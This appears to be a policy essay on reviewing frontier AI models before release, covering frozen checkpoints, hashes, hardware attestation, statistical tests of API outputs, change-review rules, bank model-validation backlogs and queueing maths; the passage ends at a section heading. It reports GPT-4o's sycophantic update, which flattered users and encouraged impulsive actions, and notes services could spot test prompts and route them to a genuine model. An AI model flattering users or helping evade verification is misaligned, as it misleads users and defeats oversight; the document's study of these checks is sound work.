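A model with its outer filters turned off still has safeguards, because its training makes it refuse some requests. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, and the model refused so many protein-design tasks that few useful results remained. CAISI and AISI also received checkpoints with reduced refusals, which are better suited to testing a model without safeguards. Even a helpful-only model can retain some reluctance. In one test that asked for detailed instructions for making influenza virus, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Opus 4 planned to withhold detail in about 2 per cent of transcripts.

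The frozen set should include the release candidate with all its settings, the same weights without outer filters, and a helpful-only version of the same generation. The helpful-only version has different weights from the product, so it is useful evidence only if the developer makes it from a checkpoint close to the final one.

Earlier checkpoints also help reviewers understand how a behaviour arose. An early checkpoint of Opus 4 sometimes referred to a fictional company from Anthropic's published experiments on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts of those experiments in the pretraining data, and added training that removed most of the behaviour. A reviewer with only the final model might have noticed a few odd remarks but would have had little chance of explaining them. Similarly, METR noted in discussing GPT-4.5 that tests of a fully trained model allow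 only limited assurances and that testing during development may be important. Developers can supply earlier checkpoints long before the review period starts, so doing this need not delay a release.

### Fixing a frozen model

One objection to freezing a model is that reviews exist to prompt fixes, so a model that never changes doesn't benefit from its review unless the reviewers found nothing that needed changing. If Anthropic had frozen and released the early snapshot of Opus 4, customers would have got a far more dangerous model than the one they received.

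This is a good argument against a rule that forbids all changes, but a freeze can forbid only those that the reviewers don't know about and have no chance to test. When they report a fault, the developer makes a new release candidate, freezes it, and gives it to them. The old candidate stays available so they can check whether the fix worked and whether it changed anything else.

A related argument is that reviewers learn more from an unhurried look at a nearly finished model than from a rushed look at the final one. This is persuasive for abilities that come mostly from pretraining, but less so for refusals and deception. Reviewers could spend most of the review period on a near-final candidate and then compare it with the final version, which would give them most of the benefits of both having enough time and examining the final model.

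The rules should also say how much review time a change adds. One option is to restart the clock, which gives reviewers the full minimum period again. This is simple and hard to evade, and it protects against a fix with unexpected side effects. But with the 30-business-day period in the earlier example, each fix would add six weeks. Developers would then have a strong reason to leave small faults unfixed, or to cover them with a filter and claim that the model hadn't changed. They would also have a reason to argue with reviewers about whether a fault was real.

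The alternative is a change review, which repeats only the parts of the review that the change could affect. Small fixes then need less review, but someone has to predict those parts correctly. Anthropic's repairs to Opus 4 involved several kinds of alignment training, so a narrow check of harmful system prompts would not have been enough. Apollo's full set of tests would have been the obvious one to repeat.

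Neither rule suits every change. A reasonable division would depend on which of the seven parts changed:

| Change after the freeze | Response |
|---|---|
| Corrected filter, or new system prompt in the developer's own app | Change review of safeguards |
| Lower numerical precision | Change review, sampling both abilities and refusals |
| Changed router | Change review of the requests that now go to a different model |
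| New tool or larger reasoning budget | Change review of abilities and refusals; restart if dangerous abilities rise materially |
| Post-training to fix one fault | Change review that repeats the failed test and a broad set of automated ones |
| Extensive post-training, or a different base model | Restart |

The line between fixing one fault and extensive post-training will cause the most disputes. Developers will usually prefer the shorter review, so the reviewers should decide doubtful cases. They should also be able to restart the review period if a change review finds a difference that the developer did not predict.

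## Checking the released model and handling later changes

A promise to release the frozen model is worth more if someone outside the product team can check it. Checking is fairly easy when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can compare the public files with the ones reviewers had. But most frontier models run on servers the developer controls, and customers see only the answers. Checking those models takes a combination of file hashes, signed records, special hardware and statistical tests.

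### Hashes and signed records

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so a developer can share it without exposing the weights.

When the review starts, the developer calculates the hash of the frozen weights and files it with a third party, such as an auditor or a government institute. The filing date could also mark the start of a waiting period. An inspector confirms that the copy the reviewers are testing has the same hash and, on release day, calculates the hash of the files on the production servers. If all three hashes match, the released weights are identical to the ones that were frozen and reviewed.

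An inspector can learn much less from a mismatched hash than from a matching one. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but not the model's behaviour, while rounding the weights changes the hash and may or may not affect behaviour. Even if the hash matches, the developer could have removed a filter or rewritten the system prompt. It could also keep the approved files on one server while a different model on another server answers customers.

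Hashing more files solves part of this problem. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced tools for signing models of any size and format. NVIDIA explains that the signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file, so a user can verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) together. A developer could add its system prompt and filters to the same list.

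A signed deployment record states what the developer has put into service. Whenever the service changes, the developer would record the time, the settings and the hashes of everything in use, and sign the record with a private key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log of such signatures, which anyone can check. If every record went into a log like this, the developer could not easily replace or backdate one later. The signature proves only that the developer made the statement, which could still be false. But a specific signed statement is easier to disprove than a claim that two checkpoints are "nearly identical".

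### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets outsiders check what software a chip is running, so they rely less on the developer's word. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor with encrypted memory, designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what is inside. At start-up, the chip calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key that nobody can extract. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

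*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ties a safety test to the model that later answers customers. The developer loads its encrypted weights and the auditor loads an encrypted test into a secure environment, so neither sees the other's secrets. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. A second environment then loads the model for customers and shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the statement. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the model and its score.

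The prototype can also handle rounded weights. An environment rounds the original weights itself and signs a statement that the weights with the second hash were made from those with the first. This proves where the rounded model came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, a rounded Llama model got 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9 per cent at higher precision, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

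Later designs cover more of the product. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds hashes of the prompt template, the software that runs the model and the security settings to what the chip signs. An independent verifier compares the signed hashes with a list that the agency using the model published in advance, so the agency cannot redefine the approved version afterwards. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that signs the system prompt, input and output together for each answer.

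Attestation is still hard to use at the scale of a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. They expected graphics chips with built-in protection to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but wrote in 2025 that these chips could not yet spread a protected model across several chips. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack these protected environments. Attestation also covers only the answers that come from inside the environment. If a router sends some requests elsewhere, customers will notice only if they check the signature on every answer.

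### Testing the answers

Outsiders with no access to the servers can still compare the service's answers with those of the reviewed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal statistical test. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each from a reference model and ten from the service. They scored the similarity of any two continuations by counting the positions where both had the same token, then calculated:

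distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance between them should be close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and counts how often the shuffled sets have a distance at least as large.

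Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting a distortion, such as heavy rounding or a hidden watermark. In summer 2024 they used it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per service, and found that 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had released. Some services' answers differed from the released model's more than a different model's answers would have.

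Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Some services return the probability that the model assigned to each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities over time. This was enough to detect one step of further training. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. The researchers monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes.

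However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach returned these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using prompts for which two or more next tokens are tied as the most likely. A slight change in the model changes their relative likelihood, which can be detected from the answers alone.

A very sensitive test can also raise false alarms, because new server software or different chips can shift the probabilities slightly. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by calibrating its test on a range of legitimate set-ups. The test kept false alarms within the intended limit on all 26 legitimate services tested. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a service that used a different model for one answer in ten.

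Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that a pass does not certify the service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest company could also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Testers should therefore use ordinary-looking prompts and ordinary customer accounts. For a model with secret weights, reviewers also need to save reference answers from the frozen copy while they still have access to it.

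Developers could start using hashes, signed records and answer tests now, without waiting for attestation to work on their largest models. An inspector can check the servers on release day, and unannounced tests from outside can detect changes on other days. None of these methods can show whether a change is dangerous.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

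The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding the model for their approval can make it more agreeable. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

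The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and no test used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some of the in-house experts who tried the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

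The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they were hard to measure and user trials looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. One of its lessons was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and it said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

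A longer review might not have prevented this, since the testers had already noticed something and OpenAI overruled them. Repeating the usual tests would not have helped either, because none of them measured the behaviour that changed. So a change review needs some open-ended testing by people, and their concerns have to count even when they aren't quantified. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, which is also a good reason not to let the developer alone decide how much review a change needs.

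Experiments on smaller models suggest that even a little training can have effects far from its target. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model for one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, their test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. Chauvin and colleagues found in a 2025 study that a single training step on ordinary conversations detectably changed a model's probabilities for what comes after the letter "x".

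These experiments measured changes in wording, most of which are probably harmless, so they do not show that every small update creates a new danger. But they make it hard to argue that reviewers can skip biology tests just because the developer trained the model only on code.

### Three classes of change

The rules for changing a frozen model also work after release, with a third class added for changes that need no re-test:

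| Class | Examples | Before the change goes live |
|---|---|---|
| No re-test | Same files on more servers of the same type; new file format with identical outputs; new app design | Signed record, then a routine check of the answers |
| Change review | New system prompt; loosened filter; rounded weights; training to fix one fault | Repeat the affected tests and a broad automated set, with some open-ended testing |
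| Full review | New base model; extensive post-training; new tool that materially increases dangerous abilities | The full minimum review period |

EU banking rules have a similar structure. Banks that use their own models to calculate credit risk need their supervisor's approval for material changes. For some smaller changes they must give two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object, and they can report the rest afterwards. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) proposes amendments under which many changes would no longer need approval. Fundamental redesigns, such as replacing a linear model with a neural network, would still need it, however small their measured effect.

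Most other changes would need approval only if they passed a numerical threshold, such as a large enough fall in the bank's risk-weighted exposures, which would let it hold less capital. AI reviewers could likewise be most suspicious of changes that favour the developer, such as one that makes the model refuse less often. Under the EBA draft, a bank must similarly give notice before making its own validation rules more lenient, but can report stricter ones afterwards. On the same principle, a developer could add a stricter filter at once and have it reviewed later, but would have to wait for the review before loosening one.

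The EBA also has a rule against splitting changes. If a bank makes similar modifications to a model one after another, it must generally add up their effects and treat them as one change. Under a similar rule, a developer that ran five short rounds of post-training for the same purpose would have to count them together. The EBA's rules require approval for fewer changes than before because, according to the EBA (2026), the number of applications had led to long approval times and delayed banks' efforts to correct faults.

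Some changes are predictable enough to approve in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can get this approval. The manufacturer submits a plan with the original device, describing each intended modification, its benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test it. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make a modification without another submission if the plan includes it and the manufacturer followed the agreed methods and met the performance targets. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to determine whether it needs another submission, and it usually does.

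An AI developer could use such a plan for weekly updates to a filter. The plan might require each new version to block at least as many requests from a set of 5,000 harmful ones as the reviewed version did, without blocking noticeably more harmless requests. An update that failed either test would go to a change review. The FDA ties a plan to the version of the device it authorised, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan must establish the plan again. An AI developer's plan should likewise lapse when the developer retrains the model extensively. A plan cannot cover changes that nobody foresaw, such as a fix for a new kind of attack.

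The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer to update its risk report when it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples of such changes include further post-training, more tools and more computing for each answer. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before offering the changed model, though it can reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that still apply. In practice, the full assessment could resemble a thorough review of the change.

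A developer that uses the Code's reduced requirements for "similarly safe" models must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in the comparison. If the reference model stops qualifying as safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Even so, GPT-4o's update would probably have passed the quick benchmarks in this comparison.

### What a short re-test can detect

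Suppose the reviewed model complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests, and reviewers want to know whether an update has raised this to 2 per cent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of requests needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives about 2,300 requests per version. The number rises quickly for rarer behaviour:

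| Rate before the change | Rate after | Requests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | About 235,000 |

Experts cannot hold that many conversations. At 15 minutes each, 2,300 conversations would take one person 575 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. Reviewers using experts can therefore detect only large changes in how often a behaviour occurs, though they may still notice a new kind of behaviour the first time they see it.

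A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. That limit may be acceptable for mildly rude answers but could be far too high for a serious harm, since a million relevant requests could produce up to 1,000 failures.

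Rare harms are very hard to find in a short re-test. If a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 relevant requests, a test of 3,000 such requests has only about a 3 per cent chance of producing even one case. Reviewers would need around 300,000 trials with no dangerous help to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that level.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose reviewers send 30 different prompts 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the prompt. They then have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent.

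Reviewers can get more from a short test by choosing harder prompts. If a set of jailbreaks already succeeds 10 per cent of the time, about 200 attempts per version are enough to detect a doubling of that rate. However, an update might affect jailbreaks and ordinary requests differently. Reviewers with access to the model's probabilities can also see that the chance of beginning a harmful answer to a given prompt has risen from 1 to 2 per cent, without collecting thousands of answers.

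AI reviewers should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, because comparing it only with the previous update can miss gradual drift. Suppose each of ten updates raises the rate of harmful answers by 0.3 percentage points, from 1 per cent at the start to 4 per cent at the end. Detecting the first increase would take about 20,000 requests per version, so reviewers who compare each update only with the one before would probably miss it. Detecting the total increase, by comparing the last update with the original, would take only about 420 requests per version. The FDA has a rule against this kind of drift. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an older one, it must use the older device as it was before any changes made under its change plan.

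### Urgent fixes

A strict freeze could force a developer to leave a known security hole open. If someone publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, attackers can use it the same day, and a ten-day change review would give them ten days to do so. OpenAI also acted quickly on the GPT-4o problem, changing the system prompt within hours of deciding that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and few people would have wanted it to wait for reviewers.

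The developer therefore needs a way to make emergency changes first and have them reviewed afterwards. It should apply only when harm is happening or likely to happen soon, and only to the smallest change that would stop it. Restoring an earlier reviewed version is usually the safest choice, if that version does not have the same fault. Turning off a tool or adding a stricter filter is also fairly safe. Retraining the model should rarely qualify, since its side effects are the hardest to predict.

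The developer would tell reviewers on the day it made the change and give them both versions. The reviewers would start a change review on the next business day and finish within ten business days. If they found that the fix created a worse problem, or if the developer did not give them what they needed, the developer would have to withdraw the fix and contain the original danger another way, such as by suspending the affected feature. Without a firm end date, a developer could keep an unreviewed change in place indefinitely by calling it urgent.

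The EU Code already lets developers file some paperwork after a release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. This delay applies only to the report and does not excuse the developer from assessing a deliberate material change before release.

Fast changes to a live model are also a security risk. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that X users received versions of the Grok chatbot with altered system prompts in three incidents that year. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An emergency change should therefore need approval from at least two people, each named in the signed deployment record.

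## Preventing a queue: what banks learned from validation backlogs

A guaranteed review period does little good if it starts while the reviewers are still busy with another model. Banks have more experience with this problem than AI companies, because a large bank uses hundreds of models and has far fewer people to check them.

### How banks schedule validation

In banking, validation is an independent check that a model works as intended. Banks schedule validations from an inventory of the models they use or are developing. The 2011 US guidance, SR 11-7, asked banks to record the dates of completed and planned validations in this inventory (FDIC, 2024), so anyone with access to it could see which validations were late.

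Banks also sort their models into tiers by how much damage an error could do. Tier 1 usually includes models used to forecast loan losses and manage the balance sheet, according to ProSight (2026), an American association of bankers. A bank validates a new model before first use, then reviews it at intervals that depend on its tier. SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year to check whether the model still worked and whether the existing validation was still sufficient. Such a review takes less work than a new validation, though people often confused the two. In 2025 the OCC told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model annually.

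European rules have similar elements. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out five principles and a formal definition of a model. The definition brought more models within the rules, according to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB recently expanded the guide's coverage of validation and machine learning, as PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025) notes.

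Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Large banks had 365 models on average, excluding six with more than 1,000 each. Across all the banks, 39 per cent of models were validated every year and 35 per cent every two or three years. The remaining 27 per cent were validated every five years, only once, or never. At these rates, a bank with 365 models would need roughly 200 validations a year, or about four a week.

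### The US guidance since April 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 and is much looser about timing. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but a bank with an urgent business need can start using a model earlier. It should then explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. The guidance sets no fixed interval for later validations. Their timing depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

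The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, but the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued alongside the guidance, also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject. The new guidance defines a model more narrowly than the old guidance did, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, so banks may stop validating some tools.

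The guidance excludes both generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for comments on how banks use them. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, which it calls "super intelligence". Under this framework, uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks may adapt the frequency and independence of their checks to each use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An AI company looking for a model rule on review deadlines will therefore find more detail in the withdrawn American documents than in the current ones.

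### Evidence of backlogs

The published surveys measure how often banks validate models and how many staff they have, but not how many validations are overdue, so the evidence for a backlog is mostly indirect.

Demand for model validation is growing faster than staff. McKinsey's survey of European banks found that the number of validations had risen by more than 10 per cent in a year, and about 80 per cent of banks expected more models to need validation in the next. In ProSight's 2026 survey, banks of all sizes said they had too few people for the way they wanted to work, though ProSight does not give the number of respondents. A ProSight summary of a 2024 survey also listed understaffed validation teams. *Model Risk*, a 2026 study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources.

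More direct evidence comes from the annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve has large banks estimate their losses in a severe recession. *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines* reports that model risk experts told Risk.net the tests' strict deadlines often left them too little time. Validation suffered because the regulator wanted it done carefully but also wanted the results on time.

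The OCC warned in its handbook that "untimely or missing validations" could lead a bank's board to make decisions based on inaccurate results. Public enforcement has been rarer. Regulators had generally been silent about model risk until January 2020, according to Stout's *BSA/AML and Sanctions Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's guide to models that detect money laundering. That month, M.Y. Safra Bank agreed to an OCC consent order that included requirements on model risk. A single order cannot show how common late validations are, or how a regulator would treat a bank whose only fault was validating its models late.

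### What banks tried

One remedy is temporary approval, which lets a bank use a model before validation is complete but limits how the model is used. For example, a bank might cap the amount it lends based on a new credit model. This is sensible in an emergency, but once the model is in use, the business has little reason to press for the validation. SR 26-2 does not set a deadline for completing it.

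The limits also work only if somebody acts when a model breaches them. Risk.net found that many banks had no documented plan for the failure of a Tier 1 model, and that even some large lenders handled breaches case by case. In ProSight's survey, 40 per cent of respondents said their bank would stop using a model if a periodic review found a severe enough problem. An AI developer that released a model to a few customers while the review continued would face the same difficulty, because a model is harder to withdraw once customers depend on it.

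Banks can also report the number of overdue validations to the board. This puts pressure on managers, but they can lower the number without doing more validation. They can extend due dates, move models to a lower tier, or do the quick reviews first and leave the difficult ones. Models missing from the inventory are never counted as overdue. In Deloitte's survey, about one bank in four either had less than 75 per cent of its models in the inventory or didn't know the proportion.

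AI systems may now be the largest gap in validation. In ProSight's 2025 survey, 14 per cent of respondents said their banks list AI systems in a separate inventory. In 2026, 59 per cent did, and 42 per cent said they never validate the systems listed there. A bank could therefore truthfully report that no models were overdue for validation even if it had never validated its chatbot.

Lighter review for the lower tiers frees staff for important models. Banks complained of using scarce staff on models that hardly mattered, according to *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*. About 30 per cent of the institutions in ProSight's survey do not validate their lowest-risk models. Orman, writing for Bank Director, advises banks that skip a validation to document how they manage the risk instead, because otherwise regulators will probably recommend a validation.

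Tiering becomes risky when a model's importance changes but its tier doesn't. Some banks now validate lower-tier models only when something such as a drop in accuracy triggers a review. But the people watching for these triggers often have an interest in the model. In Deloitte's survey, the model's owner did the monitoring at 30 per cent of banks and its developer at another 30 per cent. An AI company that lets its product team decide which updates are minor has the same conflict of interest.

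Hiring more validators is the most obvious remedy, but few people have the necessary skills. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reports that technology companies drew qualified candidates away, so banks had to outsource more of the work. In a 2024 survey of 100 risk leaders by RMA, an association of bank risk managers, 69 per cent named cost as the main obstacle to expanding validation. Banks also kept hiring people to build models. The median bank had two developers for every validator, according to RMA (2023), so validators could fall behind even as their team grew.

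If several banks depend on the same few firms, outsourcing moves the shortage to those firms. It also does not help when information validators need is missing. In ProSight's survey, only 2 per cent of respondents said vendors explained the hidden parts of their models very or extremely well, and 84 per cent said they asked for more when the documentation was deficient. A validator who is waiting for an answer may be unable to finish one review or start the next.

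Automation has helped some banks. McKinsey says it can reduce validation time by 30 to 50 per cent, but the firm also sells advice on how to do this. In Deloitte's survey, 26 per cent of banks said automation had made validation significantly more efficient, while 36 per cent had seen no effect.

### How a queue forms

AI labs differ from banks in ways that weaken the comparison. A lab releases far fewer models than a large bank validates, and it can often choose the release dates. A bank can limit the losses from an unvalidated credit model, but a lab cannot recall published weights. Banks also have supervisors who can examine their schedules. But at both, a backlog grows when models arrive for review faster than reviewers can finish them.

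Suppose a team takes 20 business days on average to review a model, and requests arrive at random. The team handles them in order, one at a time. Its load, written ρ, is the share of its time that it spends on reviews. The average wait before a review starts is then:

wait = 20 × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2

C measures how much review lengths vary. It is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. If every review takes exactly 20 days, C is 0. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, C is 1. With an average of 20 days, about one review in twenty would then take more than 60 days.

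At a load of 80 per cent, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 4. If every review takes 20 days, the average wait is 20 × 4 × ½ = 40 days, and the average time from request to report is 60 days. If review lengths are exponentially distributed with the same mean, the average wait is 80 days and the total is 100.

| Share of time the team is busy | Average days to report, if every review takes 20 days | Average days to report, if lengths vary exponentially |
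|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 40 |
| 80% | 60 | 100 |
| 90% | 110 | 200 |
| 95% | 210 | 400 |

The wait rises so steeply because a team cannot save idle time for later. If no models arrive in March and three arrive in April, two of them have to wait even though the team was free in March. A busier team has fewer gaps in which to catch up. If a manager gives more work to reviewers who are idle one day in five, and they go from 80 to 90 per cent busy, the average time to a report nearly doubles.

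### A lab with ten releases a year

A lab with ten releases a year needs 200 working days of review if each takes 20. A single team working about 250 days a year would be busy 80 per cent of the time. Even with 50 days to spare, the average report would, in the long run, arrive 60 working days after the request, or about three months.

The queue builds gradually. If the team started with no backlog and every review took exactly 20 days, the first ten requests would wait 15 days on average, and the tenth about 24. The average wait would then keep rising towards 40 days. A lab could therefore judge its staffing adequate after the first year and still have a serious backlog later.

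Small changes make a large difference at this load. An eleventh release each year would raise the long-run average from 60 days to 93. If one release in four had a fault that extended its review from 20 days to 30, as in the earlier example, and the team stayed with the model throughout, the team would be busy 90 per cent of the time and the average report would take about 128 days. If every release needed 30 days, the team would fall another 50 working days behind each year, and the queue would grow without limit.

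Suppose the lab guarantees reviewers 20 business days from the day it hands over each model, but reserves no staff. With one team and fixed 20-day reviews, in the long run only one model in five would arrive when the team was free and get a complete review within the period. About a quarter would get a partial review, and for the remaining 55 per cent, the period would end before the team had started.

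The lab can then release each model on day 21, which makes the guarantee a formality for most of them, or wait for the report and accept a backlog that delays the average release by three months. Lengthening the guarantee to 30 days without adding staff would not help much, because the period would still end before the review began for about 45 per cent of models.

Better scheduling would help more. If the lab released a model exactly every 25 business days, the same team could review all ten with no waiting. Training runs and product plans slip too often for a timetable that exact, but even a rough one would reduce the wait. The lab could give reviewers dates months ahead and move any release that missed its slot to the next free one.

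Giving minor updates a shorter review also helps. Suppose three of the ten releases are new generations that need 30 days each, and seven are minor updates that need ten. The team is busy 64 per cent of the time, and the average wait before a review starts falls to 19 days. But a minor update would still take 29 days on average from request to report, because it might have to wait for the review of a new generation to finish. The lab might then be tempted to skip reviewing a minor update, especially one that fixes something urgent.

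A second team would be more reliable. With two interchangeable teams and fixed 20-day reviews, the average time to a report would fall from 60 days to about 22. Each team would spend only 40 per cent of its time on reviews. This may look wasteful to whoever pays for it, but reviewers can use the quiet weeks to build tests, study records of training and check earlier models still in use, as long as they can drop that work when a new model arrives.

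### Evaluators with several clients

An outside evaluator that works for several labs can deliver reports sooner with the same staff if any free team can take the next model from any lab. Suppose an evaluator has four teams and serves four labs with ten releases each. If each team serves only one lab, every lab has the same queue as before, and a report takes an average of 60 days when reviews have a fixed length and 100 days when their lengths are exponentially distributed. If the labs share the teams, the averages fall to about 28 and 35 days for the same amount of work.

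This advantage depends on the teams being interchangeable. A biologist can't take over a cyberattack test, and a reviewer who knows one lab's tools will be slower with another's. Labs may also object to the same people seeing unreleased models from two competitors. If each lab insists on its own team, the evaluator loses most of the benefit of sharing.

It also depends on requests arriving independently, but launches often cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November 2025, and again in September 2026. A lab that brings a launch forward because a competitor is about to release a model adds to the evaluator's work when the evaluator is already busy.

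Suppose two labs each guarantee an evaluator 20 days, and both hand over a model on the same Monday. If the evaluator has one team and splits it equally between the models, each model has had only half a review when the 20 days end, even though both labs kept their promises. If the team reviews the models in turn, it finishes the first on time but has not started the second. The labs might not know this, because a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluator from disclosing its other work.

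To avoid this, an evaluator has to let labs reserve its staff's time, and refuse bookings when nobody is free. It should also leave some weeks unsold, because reviews overrun and launch dates move. Labs would have to pay for time they might not use. An evaluator that depends on selling every week will have no slack, and with three or four clients it could easily reach the 90 per cent load at which reports take more than 100 days.

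A shortage of evaluators could also weaken the EU code's requirement for outside review. If the good evaluators have no free staff, more developers will be able to use the code's exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

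## Applying the waiting period before internal use

A review period that covers only the weeks before public release may begin long after the developer has started using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written at the time, reports that Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. A guarantee of 30 business days for review before release would not have limited what Anthropic's staff did with the model in those months.

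That work can include AI research. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

### What a clock tied to release misses

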